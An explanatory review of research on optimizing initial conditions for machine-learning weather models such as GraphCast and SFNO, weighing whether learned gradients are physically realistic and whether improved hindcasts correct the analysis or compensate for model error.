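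Results from other models would help. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues mathematically that large, slowly changing patterns should be predictable for longer in any good model, but notes that this had been shown in practice only with GraphCast. In *Analysis of optimal atmospheric predictability using machine learning-based forecasting models* (2025), Brunstein, Lessig and colleagues set out to repeat the optimization with several models and compare the altered starting conditions with independent observations.

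### Could smoothing or ERA5 explain the improvement?

A forecast can reduce its squared error by becoming blander. Suppose that the real departures from normal have a typical size of 1 and that the forecast's departures have a correlation of 0.5 with them. If the forecast's departures also have a typical size of 1, the mean squared error is

1² + 1² − 2 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 1

Halving every forecast departure gives

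0.5² + 1² − 2 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.75

The squared error has fallen by a quarter, although the forecast pattern is no better than before.

To rule this out, Vonich and Hakim split the error into two parts:

- Information error = |S − F × r|
- Noise error = F × √(1 − r²)

S is the typical size of the real departures, F is the typical size of the forecast departures, and r is the correlation between the two. The squares of the two parts add up to the mean squared error, apart from any overall bias. In the example, halving the forecast departures lowers the noise error from 0.87 to 0.43 but raises the information error from 0.5 to 0.75, so the information error reveals a bland forecast.

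The optimized forecasts had much lower information error than the controls for pressure patterns, surface temperature, high-altitude wind and humidity. Smoothing explains little of this improvement, because the forecasts' departures from normal were about as large as ERA5's for most of these quantities. Humidity was the most smoothed, and after days 25 to 30 the forecasts became too active rather than too smooth.

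The improvement might also have depended on ERA5, which supplied GraphCast's training data and both the starts and targets of the optimization. Vonich and Hakim repeated the procedure with MERRA-2, a separate reanalysis from NASA, for the first day of each month in 2020. The loss fell as much as it had with ERA5, or slightly more, so it is unlikely that the method works only on the data GraphCast was trained to reproduce. The test can't show that the altered starts are closer to the true atmosphere, because MERRA-2 supplied both the starts and the targets, and there were only twelve cases.

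### The average change

Averaged over all 732 starts, the changes are strongest in the tropics and subtropics and resemble a stronger Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator, flows toward the poles at high altitude and sinks in the subtropics. The average change adds moisture and rising motion near the equatorial rain belt, dries the subtropics and makes the air there sink faster. It also cools the lower atmosphere over the subtropical oceans where low cloud is common. Parts of the pattern move with the seasons, with more moisture over East Asia during its monsoon in the northern summer and over northern Australia during its monsoon in the southern summer.

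Some of these changes may correct a real error in ERA5. Vonich and Hakim cite weather-balloon measurements indicating that ERA5 underestimates the high-altitude flow toward the poles. But the sample covers only one year, during which a La Niña (a cooling of the tropical Pacific) developed. GraphCast's design also affected the changes. They vary slightly less along the lines of the triangular mesh on which the network does its calculations, and the atmosphere has no such mesh.

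The average change is small compared with the individual changes. For temperature about 1.5 km up, its mean size is 0.04 K, about an eighth of the standard deviation across starts. On its own, it reduces the loss by 1–2%, but even this may be an overestimate, because Vonich and Hakim tested the average on the same 732 starts they had used to compute it.

### Why the corrections come too late

Forecasters could reuse the changes computed for a recent date if the best changes were similar from one day to the next. Vonich and Hakim correlated the changes for each start with those for later starts. For height, temperature and wind, the correlation fell to about 37% of its initial value within 1.0 to 1.5 days. Height changes lasted longest, but ordinary weather anomalies in ERA5 lasted considerably longer than any of the changes.

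A ten-day optimization for a Monday needs weather data up to Thursday of the following week. If the correlation kept falling at the slower of these rates, it would be around 0.001 by then, so Monday's changes would be useless for that Thursday's forecast. A two-day window, the shortest in the study, would leave a correlation of up to about 0.26, so the changes would account for less than 7% of the variation in those needed. The test from 1 June 2021 also suggests that such a short window does little more than delay the growth of errors.

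So far, all these results are hindcasts, which are forecasts of past weather run after the event. Voosen (2025) reported in *30 day forecast weather prediction might be able to look beyond 2 weeks* that outside experts cautioned that the adjusted starting conditions may not reflect the true state of the atmosphere. According to the American Meteorological Society's *AMS Science Preview*, finding such starting conditions in real time could substantially extend forecasts.

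Researchers are also applying the same gradients to data that forecasters do have. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes a method that keeps a learned model fixed and adjusts the model's state for six hours before the analysis time until its short-range trajectory fits the available observations.

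## What did the study of storm Xynthia show, and are the gradients physical?

*Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) used a learned model's gradients to compute which changes to the initial condition would strengthen or weaken storm Xynthia's winds in the forecast, and compared those changes with the ones computed by a physics-based adjoint model. Vonich and Hakim also used a learned model's gradients to alter an initial condition, and reduced the error of a heatwave forecast by doing so, but the Xynthia study did not try to reduce forecast error.

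Comparing a network's gradient with one calculated from the equations of physics matters because a gradient can be exact for the network but wrong for the atmosphere. The two gradients should be largest in the same places if the network has learned how moisture strengthens a storm, but they may differ if it forecasts well by relying on coincidental patterns in its training data.

### The experiment

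Xynthia formed south of the Azores on 26 February 2010, on the edge of an atmospheric river, a band of moist air about 6,500 km long and 700 km wide. It strengthened quickly as it passed Portugal and northern Spain, then reached western France on 28 February with winds above 30 m/s. More than 50 people died across several countries.

James Doyle and colleagues had studied the storm in 2014 with the adjoint of COAMPS, a regional model that includes clouds and rain. Baño-Medina and colleagues, who included Doyle and another author of the 2014 study, put the same question to SFNO. They started it from ERA5 at noon UTC on 26 February, ran it for 36 hours and calculated the mean kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay, between 43° and 48° N and between 6° and 0° W:

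KE = (1/N) Σᵢ ½(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)

Here u is the east–west wind, v is the north–south wind and N is the number of grid points in the box. A kinetic energy of 200 m²/s² corresponds to a wind of 20 m/s. Unlike the loss in the heatwave experiment, this quantity does not depend on what the weather did later.

SFNO needs six steps of six hours to reach 36 hours, so the gradient is a chain through six model steps:

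∂KE/∂X = ∂KE/∂Y × ∂Y/∂F₆ × ∂F₆/∂F₅ × … × ∂F₂/∂F₁ × ∂F₁/∂X′ × ∂X′/∂X

- X is the initial condition in ordinary units, and X′ is the same state rescaled to the standard range that the network works with.
- F₁ to F₆ are the network's outputs after each step.
- Y is the final wind over the Bay of Biscay, converted back to metres per second.

The first factor gives the effect of the final winds on the kinetic energy, and each middle factor gives the effect of one step's output on the next step's. SFNO's state is 73 fields on a quarter-degree grid, or about 76 million numbers, but backpropagation through all six steps took only minutes on one ordinary processor.

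The researchers then turned the gradient into a change to the initial condition:

ΔX = 0.4 × (F − X)² × ∂KE/∂X

F is the 36-hour forecast, so the squared term allows larger changes where a variable changes a lot during the forecast. It also makes variables with different units comparable. The factor of 0.4 limits the changes to about 1 K and 1 m/s, which are typical maximum values in estimates of analysis error. The researchers added ΔX to the initial condition for one forecast and subtracted it for another. They used a single gradient, without the repeated steps of the heatwave experiment.

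### Where the two models agreed

Both gradients highlighted a filament of moist air about 40 km wide inside the atmospheric river, running from west of the Azores toward Portugal. In both models, more moisture in the filament and less on either side of it meant stronger winds over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later. The temperature gradients followed the same filament. The gradients for the north–south wind formed an S-shaped pattern along a trough west of Portugal in both models. The moisture gradients in both were largest between the surface and the 450 hPa level, about 6 km up.

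When Baño-Medina and colleagues increased the lead time from 24 to 48 hours, the pattern in SFNO's geopotential gradient moved farther west. Weather at these latitudes generally travels east, so the air that matters for a longer forecast should start farther west.

Adding ΔX strengthened the storm's winds in the forecast, and subtracting it weakened them. The typical difference in kinetic energy per unit mass from the control forecast grew from 5–25 m²/s² after 12 hours to 15–50 m²/s² after 36 hours, with peaks of about +70 and −70 m²/s². A gain of 70 m²/s² would raise a 20 m/s wind in the control forecast to about 23 m/s, and an equal loss would lower it to about 16 m/s.

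The two responses were nearly equal and opposite, which means that SFNO still responded roughly in proportion to the change after 36 hours. An adjoint assumes a proportional response, so 36 hours was a suitable lead time for comparing the two methods.

The researchers also moved the same changes 20° west, and then 20° west and 25° north, into regions where the gradient was small. The paper reports that the forecast barely differed from the control, but doesn't show the maps. The effect on Xynthia therefore depended on the location of the changes, not just their size. But this test only compares SFNO's forecasts with each other. A gradient with no physical basis could also pass it, because it would still identify the places where changes affect SFNO's forecast.

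### Where they disagreed

SFNO's gradient also had positive values high in the atmosphere. Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason why conditions there should affect the low-level wind 36 hours later, and they suspect a spurious correlation.

SFNO also depended more heavily on geopotential than on any other kind of input, which partly hid the influence of the others. In a physics-based model such as COAMPS, geopotential follows from other variables. For example, warming a layer of air raises the pressure surfaces above it. SFNO takes geopotential as a separate input, so its gradient can point toward higher pressure surfaces without the warmer air that would raise them. The researchers found the same dependence for typhoons Lupit and Nuri.

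This may be why sea-level pressure changed less in the altered SFNO forecasts than in the COAMPS ones. Stronger winds around a storm normally go with a steeper pressure gradient, so Baño-Medina and colleagues take the weak pressure response as a sign that SFNO does not link its variables consistently.

The agreement between the models is also hard to quantify. The researchers compared maps by eye and did not calculate a correlation, because the two set-ups differed in too many ways. COAMPS started from a NOAA analysis instead of ERA5, used a different measure of humidity and different vertical levels, and included vertical wind in the kinetic energy. SFNO's patterns were coarser and generally had lower peaks. Some blurring is expected, because the filament is less than two SFNO grid cells wide.

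Xynthia was also in SFNO's training data, which cover 1979 to 2015. Baño-Medina and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because the storm appeared in only 0.01% of the training samples and covered 0.06% of the globe. Another reason to doubt that memorization explains the result is that the training data contain only what Xynthia did, while the gradient estimates how the storm would have changed with more moisture. Storms from after 2015 would still make a cleaner test.

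CW3E, the authors' research centre at the University of California San Diego, was more confident. Its notice about the study, *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025), suggests that the method could in some cases replace computationally demanding physics-based models and could help choose where research aircraft take measurements. A comparison by eye for one storm is too little evidence to justify replacing the adjoint.

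### More storms and a harder test

In a later conference presentation, *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, Doyle and Lloveras (2026) report correlations of 0.7 or more between learned and physics-based gradients in over 100 cases, for forecasts of about two days. This is much stronger evidence than the Xynthia maps, but a correlation of 0.7 means that one pattern accounts for only about half the variation in the other, so the learned gradients could still be wrong in many details.

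Doyle and Lloveras also used GraphCast to study Storm Pedro, which brought floods to France and gusts of 36 m/s to Spain in February 2026, long after GraphCast's training period. The gradient of the five-day forecast error leaned upstream with height, as adjoint gradients do. This shape makes physical sense because the wind is usually stronger higher up, so it gradually pushes a leaning disturbance upright, and the disturbance gains energy from the surrounding flow as this happens. When they applied the gradient repeatedly to improve the forecast, the resulting changes first grew mainly by drawing energy from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, as real storms at these latitudes do.

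Doyle and Lloveras conclude that GraphCast's gradients remain physically consistent for ten days or more. Adjoints cannot confirm this at such long lead times, so for ten-day optimizations like the one for the heatwave, researchers can check whether the patterns make physical sense but have no trusted gradient to compare them with.

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) found clear faults at much shorter lead times. In *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, they compared GraphCast and NeuralGCM with MPAS-A, a physics-based global model. They took the weather of 1 January 2022, changed the east–west wind at one point in the jet stream and followed the effect for six hours. In both GraphCast and MPAS-A, a wave-like disturbance spread downstream, although its size and reach differed. In GraphCast, a strong disturbance also stayed exactly where they had changed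 the wind. This did not happen in MPAS-A, and the jet stream would have carried such a disturbance hundreds of kilometres in that time.

The researchers then worked backward, asking which earlier conditions affected the temperature at that point six hours later:

- **Wind:** GraphCast's gradient had an upstream pattern much like that of MPAS-A, but it was noisier, especially in the vertical.
- **Temperature:** MPAS-A had a clear upstream pattern. GraphCast's gradient was confined to the point itself.
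- **Humidity:** GraphCast's gradient reached about as far upstream as MPAS-A's but was ten times stronger. It was strongest mostly above the 250 hPa level, where MPAS-A had no corresponding pattern.

NeuralGCM did better, with recognizable upstream patterns in the main variables, presumably because it uses a conventional physics solver to simulate air movement. It still had noise at various heights, particularly in temperature, and Tian and colleagues attribute this noise to its neural network.

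A programming error is unlikely to have caused the noise in GraphCast's gradients, because the forward and backward calculations agreed to 15 digits. The gradients were correct for the model but looked physically unrealistic. The humidity comparison is less certain than the others, because the MPAS-A adjoint leaves out clouds and radiation, whereas GraphCast's gradient includes whatever the network has learned about them. The air above 250 hPa also holds very little water vapour, so realistic changes in humidity there may have little effect on the forecast even if the gradient is large.

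The favourable and unfavourable results for GraphCast are compatible. Tian and colleagues tested one point over one model step, which exposes local irregularities. Doyle and Lloveras used forecast errors over a large region, and averaging over many points probably cancels much of the noise. The broad upstream patterns look physical in both studies, and the noise is mostly local or scattered across heights. Data assimilation is a demanding use for these gradients because many observations each come from a single place, and a faulty gradient would spread their influence to the wrong parts of the atmosphere.

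### Good forecasts with poor gradients

Comparing a learned model with an unrelated physics-based model always leaves some doubt about which differences come from the network. Chen, Zhan and colleagues removed this doubt in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) by using a much simpler system, a two-dimensional layer of fluid heated from below and cooled from above. They trained four networks on 50 simulations of the fluid and tested them on 20 others. They computed the reference gradients with an adjoint of the same simulation, so any mismatch had to come from the networks.

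All four networks forecast the fluid well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. The researchers then calculated how the mean temperature of a small region at step 20 depended on earlier conditions.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Mean gradient error | Mean similarity of pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | 0.3 |
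| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | 0.3 |

The gradient error is the size of the mismatch divided by the size of the correct gradient. Three of the four networks had errors above 1, which is worse than a gradient of zero everywhere would score. Their patterns still somewhat resembled the correct one, as measured by a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an unrelated pattern. The Swin Transformer was second best at forecasting, but its gradients were no better than those of the worst forecaster.

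The standard training method helps explain how a network can have a mismatch between accuracy and gradients. It trains the network to predict the next state correctly, and only indirectly constrains how the prediction changes when the input changes. Higgs and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their three-equation system.

Chen and colleagues also altered the starting states and reran the forecasts. Each network's gradient closely predicted that network's response, even when the gradient was physically wrong. The symmetrical response to the Xynthia changes likewise confirms that Baño-Medina and colleagues calculated SFNO's gradient correctly, but the evidence that the gradient is physically realistic is its resemblance to COAMPS.

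The poor results of FNO and AFNO don't show that SFNO's gradients are also poor, even though all three belong to the same family of networks. SFNO was trained on decades of global weather, and Chen and colleagues treat their explanations for the differences between designs as hypotheses.

### Evidence from other methods

Many forecasts lack a suitable adjoint, so researchers judge the gradients by what they know about the weather. Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025) did this for Hurricane Ian in *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, using their own model, ConvCastNet. They started from 23 September 2022, about when Ian formed in the Caribbean, and calculated how the forecast error around the storm depended on the initial condition.

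At lead times of up to eight days, the initial wind over the Caribbean mattered most. At ten and twelve days, the influential area extended upstream across the North Pacific to Asia and even Europe. Sea surface temperature mattered much more than the temperature of land or ice, as one would expect for a hurricane. Hurricane Fiona, then downstream of Ian, had little influence. The gradient suggested that moving the subtropical jet stream slightly south in the initial condition would have improved the forecast.

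All of this is plausible, but ConvCastNet has a grid spacing of three degrees, or about 330 km, so it cannot represent the core of a hurricane. The results concern the large-scale winds that steered Ian.

Perkan and colleagues also checked their gradients by replacing the tropical part of the forecast with ERA5 data as the forecast ran. This barely improved forecasts for the middle latitudes. The average gradients agreed with this result only in part, since errors at 40–50° N depended little on tropical sea temperatures but did depend on tropical humidity. The researchers suggest that stronger influences from the middle and high latitudes may have outweighed the tropical one.

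One can also look for growing patterns without calculating gradients. Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, searched for singular vectors in Pangu-Weather, meaning the small changes that grow the most over a set time. For a change v of size h to a state x, the growth is

‖M(x + hv) − M(x)‖ / ‖hv‖

where M is the forecast and the double bars measure overall size. Their method starts with random noise, runs the forecast with and without it, and takes the difference. It removes the part of this difference that earlier runs have already covered, and uses the remainder as the next change to test. After several rounds, the program combines the results to estimate which patterns grow fastest.

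The patterns the method found fitted the day's weather and, unlike most random noise, grew from the start of the forecast. Since the method uses only ordinary forecasts, these patterns cannot be a by-product of backpropagation. They are a property of Pangu-Weather. Winkler and Denhard did not need a physics-based model to find them, but the method alone cannot show that the real atmosphere would amplify them equally.

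The most direct test is to compute a change with a learned model and add it to the initial conditions of a physics-based one. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* did this for twelve western North Pacific cyclones from 2020 to 2023, none of which were in the training data of the learned model, FuXi. The researchers used FuXi to compute the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation, the most disruptive change of a limited size, for a five-day forecast of each cyclone. They then added it to the initial conditions of the physics-based model WRF, run at a similar grid spacing.

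The changes grew quickly in both models, faster than random changes or differences between successive forecasts. This is good evidence that FuXi had found patterns that also grow under the equations of physics. For long forecasts, changes to distant weather systems mattered more than changes near the cyclone.

The researchers changed only temperature and wind, and only above the 925 hPa level, about 800 m up. They left out humidity because learned models still have difficulty with moist processes. The success in WRF therefore supports the wind and temperature patterns in learned gradients, but it doesn't test the moisture filament, which is the main feature of the Xynthia result.

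## Do the changes correct the recorded weather or compensate for the model?

An altered initial condition can improve a forecast either by being closer to the true state of the atmosphere than the analysis was or by adding a new error that cancels one the model makes later. Both reduce the loss, so a better forecast doesn't show which has happened.

Suppose the analysis puts today's temperature at 10 °C, the model adds 1 °C overnight, and tomorrow turns out to be 12 °C. The missing degree can go in either place:

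(10 + 1) + 1 = 12 = 10 + (1 + 1)

The left side adjusts the starting temperature, and the right side adjusts the model. The two fit the data equally well. If today's temperature really was 10 °C, the left side predicts tomorrow's temperature correctly by starting from the wrong value.

A second day of data might settle the question. If the model falls short by a degree every day, the right side gives 14 °C for the following day and the left side only 13 °C. Some earlier studies separated the two kinds of error this way, assuming that initial errors grow from the start of the forecast while the model keeps adding new ones. But a small initial change in the atmosphere also grows, so it can look like a model error that builds up over several days. An optimization that adjusts nearly eleven million values has many ways to find such a change. However, Vonich and Hakim cite a 2001 study by David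 Orrell and colleagues, which found that small initial changes can offset a model's errors only for a limited time.

The reference data also make this distinction harder to draw. Where observations are sparse, ERA5 retains some errors of the physics-based model used to produce it. GraphCast was trained on ERA5 and may have learned some of those errors as if they were real weather.

Weather services also have to separate errors in the initial condition from errors in the model. Some versions of 4D-Var adjust both the initial condition and the model's behaviour during the assimilation window. They divide the error between the two by assuming how large an area each kind of error covers and how long it lasts. If those assumptions are wrong, they can attribute error to the wrong source.

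### An older test against observations

The same doubt applied to the adjoint-based corrections of the 1990s. Isaksen and colleagues examined it by computing corrections for every day of December 2001 and January 2002, based on the error of the two-day forecast north of 30° N. They repeated the calculation with different measures of the size of the initial change.

The measure of size matters because a gradient method looks for the change that reduces the forecast error most for its size. To compare a change in temperature with a change in wind, the method needs a way to convert between kelvins and metres per second. One measure used the energy of the changes, another used the expected errors of the background, and a third used an estimate of the errors of the analysis.

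The energy measure produced fine, wave-like corrections in the regions where storms develop most readily. The other two produced broader, smoother ones, with larger changes to the wind and smaller changes to the temperature. All three still improved the forecasts for days two to seven by a similar amount. But in some places, such as eastern Japan on 1 January 2002, the corrections had opposite signs. Where one correction warms the air and another cools it, they can't both be correcting errors in the analysis.

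The researchers then compared the forecasts with observations from wind profilers, aircraft, satellites, weather stations, buoys and balloons, typically around 100,000 for each hour of the forecast. Forecasts from the corrected analyses fitted the observations worse than the control forecasts did for about the first 12 hours, and better after that. The differences were small, but most were statistically significant. In the 2005 published version, Isaksen and colleagues add that more iterations made the early misfit larger. They concluded that the detailed structure of the corrections was not analysis error, and ECMWF abandoned a data assimilation method that relied on similar patterns.

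GraphCast's optimized forecasts are also worse than the control at first, but they are scored against ERA5, which favors the control because it starts from ERA5. Isaksen and colleagues avoided this bias by using observations as the reference. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that their corrections still need to be tested against observations. Until then, the older result is a reason for caution, since it came from only about three iterations and the GraphCast optimizations run for hundreds.

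### Transfer to Pangu-Weather

Another check is to run the altered initial condition in a different model. A change that cancels GraphCast's own errors should do little for a model with different errors, whereas a real correction to the analysis should help both. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses a similar test for changes in forecast rainfall computed with GenCast. It runs them in GraphCast and treats those that fail to transfer as likely to be specific to one model and physically implausible.

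For the heatwave, Vonich and Hakim started Pangu-Weather from the initial condition they had optimized for GraphCast over the Pacific Northwest. Pangu-Weather's control forecast had the same fault as GraphCast's, a trough where the ridge should have been. Its ten-day forecast from the optimized start had both the ridge and the heat. The ridge was slightly too weak, and the departures from normal temperature were 3–5 °C too small in places, especially over eastern Washington and Oregon. Otherwise the improvement was similar to GraphCast's.

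In 2024, Vonich and Hakim interpreted the change as mostly a correction of ERA5 and concluded that model error was not an important part of it. One event, compared on maps, is limited evidence for that conclusion. The two control forecasts also failed in the same way, which could mean either that a poor analysis caused both failures or that the two models share an error.

The larger study gave a much weaker result. Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather from all 732 optimized initial conditions, and its improvement peaked on day four, when the mean squared error in the height of the 500 hPa surface was 21% below the control's. On the same day, GraphCast's loss was 62% below its control's. In terms of typical error, the reductions were about 11% and 38%. The optimized GraphCast forecasts match height best, so comparing height alone would probably show a wider gap. Pangu-Weather did better than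 its control on average throughout the 14-day window, but some of its forecasts got worse.

Even a true correction might transfer poorly to Pangu-Weather. The model takes only one of the two optimized states as input, so it can't use the changes to how the weather was developing between them. It also can't use the changes to vertical wind and rainfall, and interpolating the data to its finer grid introduces errors.

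These handicaps probably explain only part of the gap. Vonich and Hakim also interpolated the control's ERA5 data from a one-degree grid, so both sets of Pangu-Weather forecasts had similar interpolation errors. The heatwave case lacked the same inputs, yet the transfer worked well there. Vonich and Hakim concluded from the 732 dates that the changes partly correct the analysis and partly compensate for GraphCast's errors, but they could not determine how much of each.

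### Correcting the model instead

In their November 2026 study, Vonich and Hakim tested whether changing the model can make up for a faulty initial condition, just as changing the initial condition might make up for a faulty model. They left the ERA5 initial condition alone and adjusted GraphCast with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique developed for fine-tuning large language models by adjusting relatively few numbers. They used 36 starting times, at noon UTC on the 1st, 10th and 20th of each month of 2017.

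LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and adds a correction to them. If W is a matrix of weights with m rows and n columns, the corrected matrix is

W + (α/√r) BA

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α is a constant. The product BA is the same size as W, but the optimization adjusts only the r(m + n) numbers in B and A. For a matrix of 1,024 by 512, a correction of rank r = 1 takes 1,536 numbers instead of 524,288. The price is that the correction is very simple. At rank one, every row is a multiple of the same pattern.

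Vonich and Hakim applied LoRA to the 64 weight matrices in GraphCast's central layers. They fitted a separate correction for each starting time, using the same loss and gradual widening of the window as before. A rank-one correction to all 64 matrices has 90,112 numbers, about 0.25% of GraphCast's weights. It reduced the loss on day ten by 86%, about as much as optimizing the initial condition did for the same dates. Raising the rank to 32 increased that reduction by only one percentage point. Even a correction to a single matrix, with 1,536 numbers, reduced the loss on day ten by 71%, although it made the forecast slightly worse at six hours.

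Averaged over the whole ten-day window, the loss fell by nearly the same amount whichever part the optimization adjusted.

| What the optimization adjusted | Numbers it could adjust | Reduction in ten-day loss |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition only | 10.8 million | 79% |
| Model only, one correction for the whole forecast | about 180,000 | 76% |
| Initial condition and model together | about 11 million | 80% |
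| Model only, a new correction for each day | 1.8 million | 87% |

Vonich and Hakim fitted each adjusted version of GraphCast to a single date using the ten days of weather that followed, so these versions are not better models in the ordinary sense. The optimized initial conditions depend on the same hindsight. A large reduction in error is not evidence that the initial condition was at fault, because a small adjustment to the model reduces the error almost as much with ERA5 unchanged.

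### Adjusting both at once

Vonich and Hakim next let the optimization change the initial condition and the model together. They minimized

J = L + λ₁S₁ + λ₂S₂ + μR

where L is the forecast loss, S₁ is the size of the initial change, S₂ is the size of the model correction, and R is the roughness penalty on the initial change. By raising λ₁ and lowering λ₂, or the reverse, they could shift the correction from one place to the other. They tried eleven settings for each date. At the two extremes, one penalty weight was nearly 500 million times the other.

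For each setting, they ran GraphCast with both corrections and with each separately, and Pangu-Weather with the initial change. The table gives the average reduction in the root-mean-square error of the 500 hPa height over days one to ten. Root-mean-square error measures typical error, so these percentages are not comparable with the reductions in loss above.

| Where the penalties push the correction | GraphCast, both corrections | GraphCast, initial change only | Pangu-Weather, initial change only |
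|---|---|---|---|
| Into the model | 74% | about 0% | 0% |
| Into both | about 80% | 29% | 8% |
| Into the initial condition | 77% | 75% | 13% |

The forecast quality in the first column of results hardly varies, so it can't be used to tell where the correction belongs. The other two columns show that little of the extra improvement transfers. When the penalties moved the correction from both places into the initial condition alone, the benefit of the initial change rose by 46 percentage points in GraphCast but only five in Pangu-Weather.

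The researchers had expected Pangu-Weather to do best at a middle setting, where the LoRA correction could absorb GraphCast's own errors and leave a cleaner initial condition. It did so only on day one and, more weakly, on day two. From day three, Pangu-Weather did best with the setting that put the whole correction into the initial condition, so a penalty on size evidently doesn't separate the errors by cause.

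The two corrections also depended on each other. At one setting, applying them together gave a 79% improvement, while the improvements from applying each one separately added up to 41%. Because of this dependence, neither correction can be read as a measurement of one kind of error.

### Using Pangu-Weather as a gate

The last of the joint experiments used Pangu-Weather forecasts to help choose which changes to keep. In each round, GraphCast's gradients gave a proposed change to the initial condition and a proposed LoRA correction to GraphCast. The program then ran ten-day forecasts from the proposed initial condition in both models and added up each forecast's errors in 500 hPa height. If both forecasts improved, it kept the change to the initial condition. If only GraphCast's improved, it discarded that change and kept the LoRA correction. Otherwise, it kept neither.

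The program ran 200 rounds with a five-day window and accepted 17% of the proposals as initial changes and 45% as model corrections. It ran another 200 rounds with a ten-day window, and these shares fell to 10% and 22%. On most dates, the search eventually stopped finding changes that helped Pangu-Weather.

The gate made the reductions in error much more similar between the two models. Without it, the change to the starting conditions reduced the average error in the 500 hPa height over days one to ten by 79% in GraphCast and 14% in Pangu-Weather. With it, the reductions were 31% and 21%. These are reductions in root-mean-square error. Pangu-Weather's 21% is equivalent to a reduction of roughly 38% in squared error, so it is a larger improvement than the 21% reduction in squared error on day four of the 732-date study.

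GraphCast lost little accuracy overall. Its error still fell by 75% when Vonich and Hakim applied the gated initial change together with its LoRA correction. They infer that the gate moved compensation for GraphCast's errors from the initial condition to the model correction, leaving initial changes that may be better estimates of the true atmosphere.

The drop from 79% to 31% is good evidence that much of the original improvement depended on GraphCast. But 31% isn't necessarily the share due to errors in ERA5, because the improvements aren't additive and Pangu-Weather had less room to improve. The average error of its control forecasts was 14 m smaller. The LoRA correction doesn't cleanly measure GraphCast's faults either. It improved the forecast from the unaltered ERA5 initial condition by 7% on day one but made it 9% worse on day five. If the correction helps only in combination with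 one particular initial change, it may just fit that date's weather.

The rise from 14% to 21% is weaker evidence than it looks. The gate accepted changes because they reduced Pangu-Weather's error for that date, and the researchers then scored the result with the same error for the same date, so some improvement was bound to follow. A fairer test would use a third model that played no part in the selection.

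A simpler method, stopping the ungated optimization early, also did about as well. Pangu-Weather's error often fell at first and then rose as the program continued to improve GraphCast's forecast. When the researchers took the initial condition from the point where Pangu-Weather's error was lowest, the ungated method beat the gated one on half of the 36 dates. This suggests that the early rounds make changes that help both models, while the later ones increasingly fit GraphCast alone. If so, stopping early would be a simple way to keep out some of the compensation, although choosing when to stop still requires a second model.

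Pangu-Weather is only a partly independent check on GraphCast. Both models learned from ERA5, and the check can miss any error they share. *The physics of AI weather models* (Craig, Selz and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that learned models represent the atmosphere in similar ways despite their different designs. In a workshop presentation of this work, Craig and colleagues compared the size of the models' errors in five-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height. The errors of learned models resembled each other more than they resembled those of physics-based models. A physics-based model would therefore be a stricter check.

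### The butterfly effect and the 30-day claim

Whether optimization corrects real errors in the recorded weather matters most for the forecasts that stayed close to the actual weather for about 30 days. Vonich and Hakim drew a conclusion about the real atmosphere from those forecasts, and it conflicts with the usual account of the butterfly effect.

In a simple chaotic system, errors grow at the same rate whatever their size, so each tenfold reduction in the initial error extends the forecast by the same number of days, without limit. In the strict sense of the butterfly effect, the smallest errors grow fastest. They double within hours in thunderstorms, spread to larger weather systems, and eventually spoil the whole forecast. Each further improvement in the initial conditions therefore extends the forecast by less, and no improvement can extend it beyond about two weeks.

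In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) looked for this behaviour in six learned models. They started small ensembles from 26 June 2021, when there were strong thunderstorms over North America, with initial differences a thousandth as large as the usual uncertainty in ECMWF's analyses. For comparison, they ran the physics-based model ICON at several grid spacings down to 2.5 km.

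In the finest ICON runs, the variance of the wind among the forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining. None of the learned models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger model from Microsoft, showed no fast growth. GraphCast did, but the differences were noise spread over the map, unconnected to rain. The noise came from the limited precision of the arithmetic. When the models ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor, the noise in GraphCast was about five times weaker, and the fast growth disappeared in NeuralGCM and FourCastNet, which uses the SFNO design.

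Selz and Craig then varied the size of the initial differences and measured how long the forecasts remained useful. With ICON, the gains from smaller differences levelled off at about 12 to 13 days, a figure that depends partly on the error they chose to tolerate. With Pangu-Weather, the gains didn't level off, as if forecasts could extend indefinitely. With GraphCast, they levelled off at 15 to 17 days, but only because of the model's numerical noise. Vonich and Hakim's longest optimizations used double precision, which presumably removed most of that noise and therefore GraphCast's limit.

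Newer models designed to produce ensembles have not clearly solved the problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them from the same date. In the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, small initial differences at scales of about 400 km did not grow as they should have. The other three models began with differences that were already as large as they could become at that scale, so they could not show fast growth there.

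Selz and Craig trace the failure to the training data. Analyses differ from the true atmosphere by about a thousand times more than the disturbances in their test, so a network can't learn from them how such disturbances develop. The learned models can still forecast well because today's initial errors grow mainly in large weather systems, and the models reproduce that growth well. According to earlier work by Selz and colleagues, the butterfly effect dominates only when initial errors shrink to about a tenth of their present size.

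That threshold separates the ten-day results from the 30-day ones. If errors double every day, reducing them to that threshold would gain only about three days. Gaining 20 days would require errors about a million times smaller, far into the range where learned and physics-based models disagree. This rough estimate suggests that the missing butterfly effect is a much bigger problem for the 30-day claim than for the heatwave forecast.

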